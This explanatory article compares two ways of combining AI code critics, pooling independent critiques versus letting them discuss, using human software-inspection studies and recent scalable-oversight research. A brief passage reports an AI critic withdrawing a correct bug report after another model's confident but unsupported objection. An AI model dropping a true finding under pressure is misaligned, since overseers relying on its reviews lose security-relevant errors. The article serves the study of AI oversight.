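# Do meetings between AI critics find more errors than their pooled independent critiques?

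## Two ways to combine several critics

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a program or a summary, and lists the flaws it finds. A single critic misses many flaws, so developers often run several on the same work and combine their critiques into one report. They can pool the critiques, which means that each critic works alone and the report keeps every flaw that any of them found. They can also hold a meeting, in which the critics read and respond to one another's findings before they issue a joint report. Software engineers have studied the same choice in people since the 1990s by comparing inspection meetings with the combined lists of reviewers who never met. In both cases, the question is which method finds more real errors and how many false alarms each produces.

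Suppose three AI critics, A, B and C, check a program of 50 functions that a language model has written for a file server. One function must refuse to open any file outside the directory "/safedir". It tests whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", so it also opens files in "/safedir-old". Only C notices this. If the developers pool the critiques, C's finding goes into the report even if A and B would have disagreed with it. If the critics meet, A might recognise a related mistake in a function that nobody had flagged after hearing C's finding. But A and B might also persuade C that the test is sound, and the report would then omit the security hole.

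### Why overseers use AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), an OpenAI critic called CriticGPT caught the faulty path test in code by ChatGPT. Researchers build such critics to help with scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give useful feedback on work that they find hard to judge. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which are only as good as the raters' ability to spot what is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who had these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The approach assumes that checking a critique is easier than producing one, just as confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is usually less work than finding it.

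McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, and CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who could see CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

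Critics have since moved into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a successor that can search a whole code base and run the code. OpenAI uses it to review every change its engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a service that sends a team of agents to examine each change in parallel, typically for $15 to $25 a review. Now that reviews by several critics are a commercial product, developers routinely have to decide how to combine the critics.

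### Inspections, and where reviewers should find errors

The human precedent is the software inspection. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure IBM developed. A team of about four people first hears an overview of the program, and each member then studies the design documents alone. The team next meets for the inspection itself, for no more than two hours at a time. Afterward, the author repairs the errors and a moderator makes sure that every repair is complete.

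The meeting follows strict rules. One member, usually the programmer who will write or has written the code, paraphrases the design piece by piece, covering every branch of the logic at least once. The others interrupt with questions, and the team pursues a question only until it recognises an error. Fagan defined an error as any condition that makes the program malfunction or prevents it from producing its specified results. The moderator notes the error, its type and its severity, and the reading continues. The team is not supposed to look for solutions during the meeting.

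Fagan saw the meeting as the place to find errors and gave the purpose of individual preparation as "education". Members sometimes came across flagrant errors while they prepared, but far fewer than in the meeting, and Fagan expected a good moderator to get more out of a team than you would expect from its size. In one project at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand lines that were ever found, or 82%. But that figure covers the inspection as a whole, and Fagan had no comparison group whose members searched alone and then merged their lists. People told to study a program will also find fewer errors before the meeting than people told to search for them.

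Nine years later, *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) took the opposite view, though it criticized conventional design reviews in general and did not mention Fagan. In its account, a crowd of reviewers receives more documents than anyone can read, sits through a presentation and then holds a round-table discussion. No one is responsible for any particular part. It argued that reviewers who feel unsure or intimidated can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet, and that it is hard to pursue a detailed point in a large meeting.

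In their alternative, which they used on flight software for a US Navy aircraft, reviewers searched for errors individually. Each reviewer received a questionnaire matched to his or her expertise, with questions that no one could answer by skimming. For example, one question asked which of the listed assumptions showed that a function could work as described, because it would have been too easy to say yes if asked only whether there was such an assumption. The designers read the answers and then discussed them with reviewers one-on-one or in small groups. Most of the conversation was therefore between a reviewer and a designer, and seldom among the reviewers, which makes the method close to pooling. Parnas and Weiss were convinced that it found many more errors than a conventional review, but they gave no counts.

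*An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings* (Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, 2003) points out that studies of meetings differ so much in their results partly because they give the meeting different jobs. If reviewers have only familiarised themselves with the program beforehand, nearly every error will first come up in the meeting. If they have already searched it thoroughly, little is left to discover, and the meeting mainly collects their findings and removes the mistaken ones. Meetings of this second kind have often failed to find more errors than pooling does. AI critics nearly always resemble the reviewers who have already searched thoroughly, since the usual prompt asks each of them for a full critique from the start.

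### Gains, losses and false alarms in one example

Suppose the file-server program has ten errors, numbered 1 to 10, each in a different function, and the other 40 functions are correct. Working alone, A finds errors 1, 2, 3 and 4, B finds 3, 4 and 5, and C finds 4 and 6. Error 6 is the faulty path test. A also raises two false alarms (reports of flaws that do not exist), B raises two and C raises one, each about a different correct function.

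A report's recall is the share of the program's true errors that it contains. Fagan called this error detection efficiency. The report's false-alarm rate is the share of correct items, here functions, that it flags. A's recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and its false-alarm rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%.

The three critics made nine true findings between them, but these cover only six different errors, because A and B both found error 3 and all three found error 4. The pooled critiques therefore contain errors 1 to 6, a recall of 60%. (Inspection researchers call a group whose lists are pooled this way a nominal team, a team in name only.) Errors 1, 2, 5 and 6 are lone findings, meaning that only one critic found each. B and C add only errors 5 and 6 to A's list. The pool also contains all five false alarms.

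When the critics meet, they discuss error 3, and B sees that the same faulty assumption breaks another function, so the team adds error 7. This is a meeting gain, a true error first found during the meeting. When they reach error 6, A and B object that the program converts every path to its absolute form before testing it. This is true, but the conversion doesn't solve the problem of directories with similar names. C gives in anyway, and the team removes the finding. This is a meeting loss, a true error that someone found alone but the team left out of the joint report. The critics also identify three of the five false alarms during the discussion.

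| Report | True errors reported | Recall | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 2 | 5% |
| B alone | 3, 4, 5 | 30% | 2 | 5% |
| C alone | 4, 6 | 20% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Pooled critiques | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Meeting | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 60% | 2 | 5% |

The number of true errors in the joint report equals the number in the pool, plus the gains, minus the losses. Here that is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6, so the meeting has no net effect on recall. The meeting would have looked like a success if a study had counted only gains, or a failure if it had counted only losses.

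Such losses do occur between AI critics. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes one model that reported a real bug, then withdrew the report after another model answered confidently without citing any code.

Whether the meeting was worth holding depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The pool produces eleven reports and the meeting eight, with six true reports in each. Grünbacher and colleagues hold that losing one true error is usually considerably worse than keeping one false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in their code reviewer to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them with spurious complaints. They count a finding as worth showing only when the expected benefit of a correct report exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a wrong one. For automated checks during a model's training,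 they prefer to catch as many errors as possible. Errors also differ in severity. If error 6 is a security hole and error 7 a misplaced label, losing the first and gaining the second is a bad trade, even though the number of true errors found stays the same.

Adding critics to a pool increases false alarms as well as recall. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that any two imperfect detectors that miss different things necessarily have higher recall together than either has alone. False alarms also accumulate, so recall alone is a poor measure of a pool. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) always reports both. Dong had an AI critic read 110 faulty programs that had already passed their visible tests, along with 150 correct ones, and counted a program as flagged if at least one reading reported a problem serious enough to block it. One reading flagged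 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. With twenty readings from three groups of critics, the figures rose to 48.2% and 36.0%. Because Dong scored whole programs, a reading could get credit for flagging a faulty program even if it misidentified the fault.

### A union is different from a vote

Pooling takes the union of the critics' findings, so a finding enters the report if at least one critic made it. Most research on discussion among AI models has used a majority vote instead. In this research, known as multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote on the final answer. The natural control is to have the same models vote on their initial answers without any debate.

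In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this comparison on seven benchmarks, mostly of question answering, with five copies of a small model. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a plain vote and 73.8% for the best of nine debate arrangements. They explain the result with a mathematical model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and adds one to an answer's weight whenever another agent gives that answer. An agent with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. If five other agents have the same weights, three of them on average will give the right answer, and the agent's expected probability of answering correctly becomes (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In this model, debate makes individual agents more or less accurate but doesn't improve their accuracy on average.

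Even this comparison is unsettled. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that interaction can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate and voting at equal computing power and found debate about one percentage point more accurate in two models, with an inconclusive gain in a third. But unanimous wrong answers became more common in all three.

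None of this settles whether a meeting of critics finds more errors than their pooled critiques. A question has one right answer, so when one model says "7" and another says "9", somebody has to choose between them. Findings can simply be pooled, because error 5 and error 6 can both be real. The file-server program shows how much voting and pooling can differ. If the three critics kept only the findings that at least two of them had reported, the report would contain errors 3 and 4 and no false alarms. Its recall would be 20%, half of what A achieved alone. The meeting finds four more errors than this vote, but no more than the union. An experiment that used the vote as its control would therefore credit discussion with finding errors that pooling would also have kept.

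Developers of code-review products have had to choose between these rules. *Bug bot efficiency*, a user's forum post, quotes Cursor on an early version of its reviewer, Bugbot. That version made eight parallel passes over a change, discarded any bug that only one pass had found, and sent the rest to another model for checking. Anthropic says each agent in its own service looks for a different class of problem, and a separate step then tests the findings against the code's actual behaviour. When agents specialise like this, most real errors are likely to be found by only one agent, so a majority rule would discard them before they were checked.

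## How many errors meetings add and how many they lose

Among human reviewers, meeting gains (errors first noticed in the meeting) range from almost none to most of the errors in the joint report. Two counts at the American telephone company AT&T differ widely. Lawrence Votta, a researcher there, measured the gains in a set of design inspections in the early 1990s. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) puts his average at about 5%, or one error in a report of 20. That paper gives his sample as 20 inspections and other AT&T papers give it as 50, although Votta co-wrote them all.

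Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, found a figure six times as high. They followed a project building a compiler for a telephone switch. Over 18 months the developers inspected 88 pieces of code and held 130 meetings, since some pieces went to two separate teams. The researchers drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and put one, two or four on each team. Reviewers wrote down every suspected error while they prepared. In the meeting one of them paraphrased the code, as in Fagan's procedure, and the code's author kept the joint list. One of the researchers sat in on 125 of the meetings, partly to stop reviewers from adding errors that first came up in the meeting to their preparation forms, which would have hidden meeting gains.

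Meeting gains made up 30% of all the errors these teams found. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994), in a preliminary report of the same title, reported 33% after the first 17 inspections, and Porter, Toman and colleagues, in an interim report, also reported 33% after 34. McCarthy and colleagues note that many meetings produced no gains, while in some as many as 80% of the errors were new.

### Gains depend on how hard people looked beforehand

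The 1994 report suggested three possible reasons for the gap between 5% and 33%. Votta studied design documents rather than code, design teams were larger, and design reviewers may have prepared more thoroughly because a mistake in a design does more damage. The final data give little support to the team-size explanation, since gain rates were about the same with two reviewers as with four.

McCarthy and colleagues found that when certain developers were on a team, its meeting turned up many new errors. The researchers asked the developers how they worked and found that preparation meant different things to them. Some searched the code for errors on their own and used the meeting mainly to tell the author what they had found. Others read the code to get familiar with it and left the search for the meeting. This second group was departing from the project's procedure, which told everyone to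 search during preparation.

McCarthy and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and said they had found no simple explanation for the gap. An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose three people review the file-server program, which has ten errors. They search it thoroughly on their own and find six errors, then find one more in the meeting. One of the seven errors in their report is a meeting gain, so the gain rate is 14%. Now suppose the same three people only skim the program beforehand, note two errors, and find the other five in the meeting. The programmer receives the same list of seven errors, but the gain rate is 71%, five times as high.

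Fagan's inspections, which left the search to the meeting, are the extreme case. They are good evidence that people who read a program together can find many of its errors. Votta's 5% doesn't contradict this, because it measures what a meeting adds after people have already done most of the searching. Watts Humphrey's textbook figure of about 25%, which Porter and colleagues cite, lies between the two. The low figures are probably the better guide for AI critics, which usually search thoroughly before they talk.

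### Suppressed issues and lost errors

The AT&T researchers also measured a "suppression rate", the share of the issues a reviewer noted in preparation that did not make it onto the meeting's joint list. It was 31% in the 1994 report, 25% in the interim report and 26% at the end of the project.

These figures cover all the issues reviewers raised, most of which were not errors, so they can't be read as loss rates for errors. Only 13% of the issues reviewers wrote down in preparation were true errors. The rest were false alarms or requests to make the code more readable or match a coding style. The meetings dropped about 26% of the issues, which could have included all of the true errors or none of them.

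Porter and colleagues had no good way to tell whether the issues a meeting dismissed were true errors. They judged whether an issue was a true error by whether the author later repaired it, and authors had little reason to repair something the meeting had dismissed. A true error that the team wrongly dismissed would therefore probably be missing from the data. To count losses reliably, researchers need to know which findings are true without relying on the meeting's verdict. That is easier in a university experiment, where they can hand out a document whose errors they already know.

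### Experiments that counted both

Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001), in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, had more than a hundred undergraduates inspect requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. They compared each team's joint report with the pooled lists of its members. The pooled lists contained more true errors, because the meetings lost more errors than they added. Most of the lost errors had been found by only one member.

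*Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* (Halling and Biffl, 2002) found the same pattern in 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. The more members had found an error on their own, the less likely the meeting was to lose it. Losing errors that only one member found is particularly harmful because those errors provide much of the benefit of having several reviewers. If all the members found an error, any one of them working alone would have reported it.

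Halling and Biffl also compared the results by severity of error. The pooled lists did significantly better than the meetings' joint reports at every level, including serious errors.

Grünbacher and colleagues give figures for the 16 teams that worked on paper with checklists in this family of experiments. Each team had about five students, and the document contained 86 known errors. The researchers asked the students to use the meeting both to discuss the errors they had already found and to look for new ones. On average, a meeting lost 32.2% of the errors that its members had found alone and gained 23.2%, for a net loss of 8.9%.

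The net change varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about two teams in five reported more errors after the meeting than their members had found alone. With 16 teams, the standard error of the average is 33.9/√16, or about 8.5 points, so the average is only about one standard error below zero. Taken alone, these results are compatible with meetings causing no net change on average. Halling and Biffl's 31 teams and the study by Bianchi and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a net loss. In an earlier student experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

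The published standard deviations were 17.5 points for gains and 19.2 for losses. If the two had varied independently, the net change would have had a standard deviation of √(17.5² + 19.2²), or about 26 points. The actual figure was 33.9, which implies a correlation of about −0.7 between gains and losses. Teams that gained many errors tended to lose few, so some teams seem to have held much better meetings than others.

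Meeting time may be part of the reason. Halling and Biffl found that teams that put more effort into the meeting gained more errors, and concluded that members need enough time to build on one another's findings. Effort varied widely among the teams that worked on paper, with a mean of 293 minutes and a standard deviation of 129. But teams may also have met longer because they kept finding errors. Even if longer meetings do cause larger gains, the members could have spent the extra time rereading the document on their own. Poor note-taking may also play a part, since a team that wrote down little of what it discussed would appear to lose many errors and gain few.

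The loss rate can also be far below a third. In a later experiment, Grünbacher and colleagues gave teams a voting tool and asked them only to sort true errors from false alarms. Those teams lost 2.7%.

### The totals behind the percentages

These studies use different denominators for their gain rates. Porter and colleagues divided the number of errors first found in the meeting by the number the team reported. Grünbacher and colleagues appear to have divided by the number that members had found before the meeting, which is the denominator they describe for losses. A researcher who knows every error in the document can also divide by that total, as when measuring recall.

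For example, a team might review a document with 40 known errors. Working separately, its members find 20 of them in total. In the meeting they add 5 and drop 8, so the joint report contains 17.

| Total used | Gain rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 errors in the joint report | 29% | not defined |
| 20 errors found before the meeting | 25% | 40% |
| 25 errors found by anyone at any time | 20% | 32% |
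| 40 errors in the document | 12.5% | 20% |

The same five errors give a gain rate of anything from 12.5% to 29%, depending on the total they are divided by. (The first row has no loss rate because the lost errors are not in the joint report.) Dividing by the joint report is especially awkward because that total shrinks whenever the team loses an error. If this team had dropped 13 errors instead of 8, its report would have contained 12, and its gain rate would have risen from 29% to 42% even though the meeting would have been worse.

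Something similar happens with the students who worked on paper. For every 100 errors that the members of an average team had found alone, the meeting lost about 32 and added about 23, which leaves 91 in the joint report. The 23 new errors are about 25% of those 91. On AT&T's measure, then, these meetings had a gain rate of about 25%, not far below the 30% of the code inspections, even though they ended with fewer errors than they started with. (The conversion is approximate because it starts from averages across teams.)

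A short formula connects the two kinds of rate. Let P be the number of true errors in the pooled lists and J the number in the joint report. Let g be the share of the joint report that is new, and l the share of the pool that the meeting loses. The errors that members brought to the meeting and that survived it number (1 − l)P. They are also the part of the joint report that is not new, (1 − g)J. Setting these equal gives

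J/P = (1 − l)/(1 − g).

The joint report is therefore longer than the pool only if l is smaller than g. Votta's design teams, with a gain rate of 5%, would have reported fewer errors than their pooled lists contained if they lost more than 5% of the pooled errors. The code inspection teams, with a gain rate of 30%, could have lost 30% and still matched their pooled lists. At the students' loss rate of 32.2%, the design teams would have reported about 71% as many errors as their pooled lists contained, and the code teams about 97%. Professional developers may well lose fewer errors than students do, but a gain rate of 5% would offset only a very small loss.

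### Professional teams at Mitsubishi Electric

In the most direct challenge to the sceptical studies, Kuno, Nakajima and colleagues in Japan presented data that they said contradicted Porter's finding that meetings contribute little (*A study on the effectiveness of peer review meeting*, 2013). Their later paper, *A Study on the Effectiveness of a Review Meeting* (2015), gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Thirteen teams of six professional developers inspected a 12-page requirements document for a household appliance. They searched it individually with a checklist, then met to report their findings and look for more errors. On average, 21.8% of a team's errors were meeting gains. Kuno and colleagues compared this with 9%, a rate they calculated from a chart of an experiment by Porter's group at the University of Maryland.

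*ピアレビュー手法に基づくソフトウェア品質の改善に関する研究* (Kuno, 2015), a doctoral thesis on improving software quality through peer review, lists the counts for each team. One team found 33 errors, only one of them in the meeting, and another found 13, seven of them in the meeting. The 13 teams together found 335 errors, of which 67, or 20.0%, were meeting gains. The average of the teams' percentages is slightly higher, at 21.8%, because it gives a team with 13 errors as much weight as a team with 38. The thesis's printed percentages for five of the teams match the counts only if you divide by the first team's total of 27 instead of their own, but the average is correct.

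Kuno and colleagues suggest reasons why their teams gained more than the Maryland ones. The developers knew the kind of product they were inspecting, whereas the Maryland reviewers had to understand an unfamiliar system that monitors water levels. Teams of six could also fill all the roles a meeting needs, which is difficult with three people. According to the thesis, each developer also searched from an assigned point of view, such as that of the customer or the tester.

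They also argue that the Maryland reviewers had too little time to prepare, and that a meeting achieves little if its members have not searched properly beforehand. In their own experiment, two developers first confirmed that half an hour was enough to cover the whole document, and all 78 participants later agreed. But the document was 12 pages long, which left two and a half minutes a page, while the Maryland reviewers had two and a half hours for 24 pages, or more than six minutes a page. So the Mitsubishi teams may also have gained more from meeting because they had searched less beforehand and missed more errors. The experiment did not vary the preparation time, so it can't separate these explanations.

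Mitsubishi had also changed how its developers met. Kuno timed what people did in earlier review meetings and found that some involved little searching for errors. In one meeting of 14 people, reading the document aloud took up 74% of the time. The company then introduced rules that had the moderator cut off long discussions and proposals for repairs, and had everyone take turns reporting problems. Participants had spent an average of 9.6% of the time pointing out problems in 12 earlier meetings. This rose to 26.4% in eight later ones, and they raised more problems per unit of time. This suggests that some of the disappointing results elsewhere could reflect badly run meetings. But the better-run meetings may not have discovered more problems, because participants also use meetings to report what they had already found alone.

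Kuno and colleagues make a good case that professionals can find many new errors in a meeting. Their experiment doesn't show whether meetings beat pooling, because it had no teams that worked without a meeting and the published results don't include losses. The 13 meetings found 67 new errors, so they produced a net gain only if they lost fewer than 67 true errors in total, or about five per meeting.

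## Whether gains come from talking or from looking again

Reviewers in a meeting hear one another's findings, but they also spend another hour or two with the work, so they might find new errors even without the discussion. In the file-server example, B found error 7 after the critics had discussed error 3. The discussion may have helped, but B was also going through the program for a second time and might have found error 7 by rereading it alone. A gain rate counts the error either way, so we can't conclude from Mitsubishi's 67 new errors that discussion helped.

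To tell whether critics find new errors by talking or by looking again, researchers need a comparison group that spends the same time rereading the work independently instead of meeting. If rereading finds as many new errors as the meeting does, the discussion itself has not helped find errors.

The AT&T researchers got this idea from their field notes on the code inspections, where about 30% of the reported errors were meeting gains. McCarthy and colleagues went back through the notes and counted how often someone found an error during a group discussion or immediately after it. They could do this for 40% of the inspections, and in those only 30% of the meeting gains came during or right after a visible discussion. If those inspections were typical, about 9% of all reported errors (30% of 30%) came from discussion, and another 21% were found in the meeting without it. The count is rough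 because it can miss errors that a reviewer noticed thanks to a remark made an hour earlier, and it can include errors that a reviewer was about to spot anyway.

### A second reading in place of the meeting

McCarthy and colleagues then ran an experiment at the University of Maryland in the spring of 1995. The reviewers were 21 graduate students in teams of three, and more than half had worked in industry for at least two years. Each team was to inspect two requirements documents. One described a water-level monitor for a steam generator and had 42 known errors in 24 pages. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26 known errors in 31 pages. The researchers had planted none of these errors.

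Every inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours each. Under the first method, the students spent the first phase getting familiar with the document, without taking notes, and then met to search it together, much as Fagan had recommended. Under the second, they searched for errors alone and then met to combine their findings and look for more. Under the third, they searched alone twice and never met, and the researchers pooled the lists from both searches. All three methods took the same amount of the students' time.

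Teams that searched twice found 46% of the known errors on average, compared with 23% for those that searched and then met and 19% for those that prepared and then met. These averages overstate the difference because the methods were unevenly spread over the two documents in the 13 inspections that remained after illness forced one team to drop out. Four of the five double searches were on the water-level document, where teams found 43% of the errors on average. Four of the five inspections that began with preparation were on the cruise-control document, where teams found 21%.

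| Document | Prepare, then meet | Search, then meet | Search twice, no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | 38% | 29% | 29%, 43%, 55%, 62% |
| Cruise control | 8%, 12%, 19%, 23% | 19%, 27% | 42% |
| Average, both documents weighted equally | 27% | 26% | 45% |

If the documents are given equal weight, searching twice beats the preparation method by about 18 points instead of 27. That lead is still large, but it comes from very few teams. On the water-level document, one of the teams that searched twice did worse than the team that prepared and met. On the cruise-control document, only one team searched twice, though it beat all six teams that met.

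Shuffling the recall figures at random among the teams that inspected each document shows how easily luck could produce this pattern. The team that searched the cruise-control document twice would have the highest recall in one shuffle out of seven. The two teams that met over the water-level document would do as badly as they did, or worse, in three out of 15. Both would happen in three out of 105 shuffles, or about 3%. This treats the 13 inspections as independent, although most teams appear twice. The result is suggestive, and McCarthy and colleagues wrote that they needed more data before drawing definite conclusions.

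Errors lost in meetings don't explain the gap. The teams that searched and then met lost only about 5% of the errors they had found, compared with 32% among Grünbacher's students. The gap seems to have arisen in the second phase, since on the water-level document the teams that would later meet and the teams that would search again had done about equally well in the first. The cruise-control data were too limited to tell.

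The three members of the cruise-control team that searched twice recorded 4, 1 and 3 errors on the first reading and 1, 4 and 3 on the second. Their pooled list had 11 different errors. They can have found at most eight of these on the first reading, so the second added at least three.

The comparison unnecessarily disadvantaged the preparation method. Students using it had to remember any errors they noticed until the meeting, because the researchers allowed no notes and collected the documents after the first phase. Any errors they forgot would lower their measured recall, and nobody could measure how many there were. The teams that searched and then met are the fairer comparison, but there were only three of them.

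### Errors that only a meeting would find

Meetings that find fewer errors overall would still be worth holding if they found a kind of error that people working alone nearly always miss. McCarthy and colleagues looked for such "meeting-sensitive" errors by comparing how often teams found each error with and without a meeting. Teams found nine of the 42 errors in the water-level document, and three of the 26 in the cruise-control document, more often with a meeting.

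Those counts mean little with so few teams. Only two teams met over the water-level document, while four searched it twice, so an error found by one team of each kind had a detection rate of 50% with a meeting and 25% without. On average, teams that met found 33.5% of the errors, and teams that searched twice found 47%. If those were each team's chances of finding any given error, about 11 of the 42 errors would still have a higher detection rate with a meeting, purely by luck. The real number would be lower because some errors are so hard that no team finds them, but a count of nine is no sign that meetings are better at finding certain errors.

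The researchers had no theory of which errors should need a meeting, so they couldn't pick out a group in advance and test it. Instead they simulated inspections in which some share of the errors was easier to find in a meeting, to see whether they could detect the difference. Even with 25 simulated inspections for each method, those errors had to be about one and a half times as easy to find in a meeting as without one for the difference to be statistically detectable. In many of the simulations, a document with such errors looked the same as one without them. The 13 real inspections could therefore have missed a sizeable class of errors that are easier to find in a meeting.

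The team repeated the experiment in the autumn of 1996 with 27 professional software developers. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) summarises both runs. The inspections without meetings again found more errors, and the advantage again came from the second phase. Reviewers who searched before meeting did not find significantly more or fewer errors overall than those who only prepared. Leaving the search to the meeting, as some of AT&T's developers did, therefore raised the gain rate without increasing the total number of errors found.

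*A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, gives a later count, in which teams that met found 5 of 42 errors more often than teams that didn't. Only one of those differences was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce across 42 comparisons. According to the slides, the double searches also generated the most false alarms, which is the main drawback of leaving out the meeting.

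### A second experiment and 3,000 industrial inspections

*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports an independent test at the University of Hawaii that compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three students. CSDL, the laboratory that ran the test, describes the design in its publication list, under Tjahjono's thesis. Each group reviewed two pieces of source code, working together on one and separately on the other, and the researchers pooled the separate findings. Software recorded what the students did, so the study could also look for synergy, meaning errors that one member found because of what another had contributed.

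The meetings produced synergy, but it did not add significantly to the number of errors found. Neither method found significantly more errors than the other. Meetings took significantly more effort and produced fewer false alarms, and the students preferred them.

In the Hawaii study, reviewers who worked alone did about as well as those who met, and with less effort, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. If the reviewers who worked alone had spent the time they saved on another reading, they would probably have found more errors. The Hawaii result therefore doesn't conflict with the Maryland one, even though only the Maryland teams did better without a meeting.

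Porter and Johnson, who led the two projects, later reanalysed both experiments in a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997). They found many similarities, which they took to strengthen each study's conclusions. In both experiments, meetings did not find more errors than people working alone. The stronger claim, that a second reading finds more errors than a meeting, still depends on the Maryland experiment.

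Both experiments mostly used students and short documents. The industrial evidence is much larger but less controlled. *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* (Perpich, Perry and colleagues, 1997) used records of almost 3,000 inspections at Lucent, an equipment maker. One part of the company already collected reviewers' findings at their desks for some inspections and in meetings for others. In new code, the 202 desk inspections found an average of 30 errors per thousand lines and the 441 meetings found 29. In repaired code, 2,152 desk inspections found 3.1 per thousand lines and 197 meetings found 3.7.

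Perpich and colleagues concluded that desk inspections were no less effective than meetings. They dismissed the statistically significant difference in repaired code because it was tiny compared with the error rates in new code. But repaired code contains few errors to begin with, and meetings found about 19% more of them than desk inspections did. The nearly equal rates in new code also depend on giving every inspection the same weight, however long the code. Dividing the average number of errors by the average number of lines gives about 24 errors per thousand lines for desk inspections and 27 for meetings.

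No one assigned changes to meetings at random, either. In repaired code, the changes that went to a meeting were more than twice as long as the others, and developers may have called meetings for the changes they trusted least. Meetings would then find more errors because there were more to find. The records show that skipping the meeting caused no large drop in the number of errors found, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

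Lucent's developers later adopted hyperCode, a web tool that replaced the meeting with comments in the margin of the code. Reviewers could see one another's comments as they worked, so they were having a slow written exchange rather than only pooling independent critiques. Porter and Votta reported early results showing that inspections took about 25% less calendar time with no apparent loss of effectiveness.

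### The same confusion in AI debate

*PACE* (2026) notes that researchers have often compared new methods of debate between language models only with a single model answering once, a flaw that the Maryland study tried to correct. A debate involves many more model calls, and Choi and colleagues found that a plain vote over several answers already beats a single one. *PACE* also reviewed three earlier studies that included a repeated-answer control. Debate beat the control in only 17% to 21% of their comparisons.

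*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a control that used the same number of responses but no discussion. Three small models debated for three rounds, giving nine responses in total. The debates corrected more wrong answers than they introduced, and they raised accuracy over a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But a majority vote over nine independent answers did as well as debate on the first two, and 2.3 points better on the common-sense questions.

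*RedDebate* (2025) is an exception. In it, models debated how to answer prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. Raising the number of independent answers from three to five barely changed the rate of unsafe answers in three of the models, even though five answers used more text per model than the debate did. Debate reduced unsafe answers by more. Evidently, a model repeats some failures however often it tries, and only an outside objection changes its answer.

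For critics, the matching control is a curve showing how many more errors each extra reading adds to the pool.

### How much each extra reading adds

Dong measured such a curve. Claude Haiku 4.5 went through 540 programming problems twice, writing a short Python function for each problem with a few tests in view. Dong kept the programs that passed these visible tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to sort them into correct and faulty programs. The critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, was given the specification, the visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests. It read each program eight times, with no access to its earlier readings.

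Union recall at K is the share of faulty programs that at least one of K readings flagged. Dong averaged it over every possible set of K readings out of the eight (all 28 pairs when K = 2), so that the result wouldn't depend on the order of the readings. This average rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight.

The eighth reading still added 1.93 points. The critic flagged 33 faulty programs at least once, and 17 of those were flagged in exactly one of the eight readings. Removing a reading at random would lose each of those 17 programs with probability 1/8 and none of the others, so the expected loss is 17/8, or about 2.1 programs, which is 1.93% of 110. Before the study began, Dong had decided to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point, so by that standard it had not flattened.

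The readings gave diminishing returns, with the fourth adding 2.9 points. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, so that every faulty program had a 10.7% chance of being flagged in each reading, eight readings would have flagged 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60%, of the faulty programs. They actually flagged half that share, because the critic finds some faults repeatedly and misses others almost every time.

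After 20 readings, three different critics had still not flagged 57 faulty programs, and more readings may never catch many of them. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the specification did not settle what the program should do in the case the hidden tests checked. Critics in a meeting would have worked from the same specifications.

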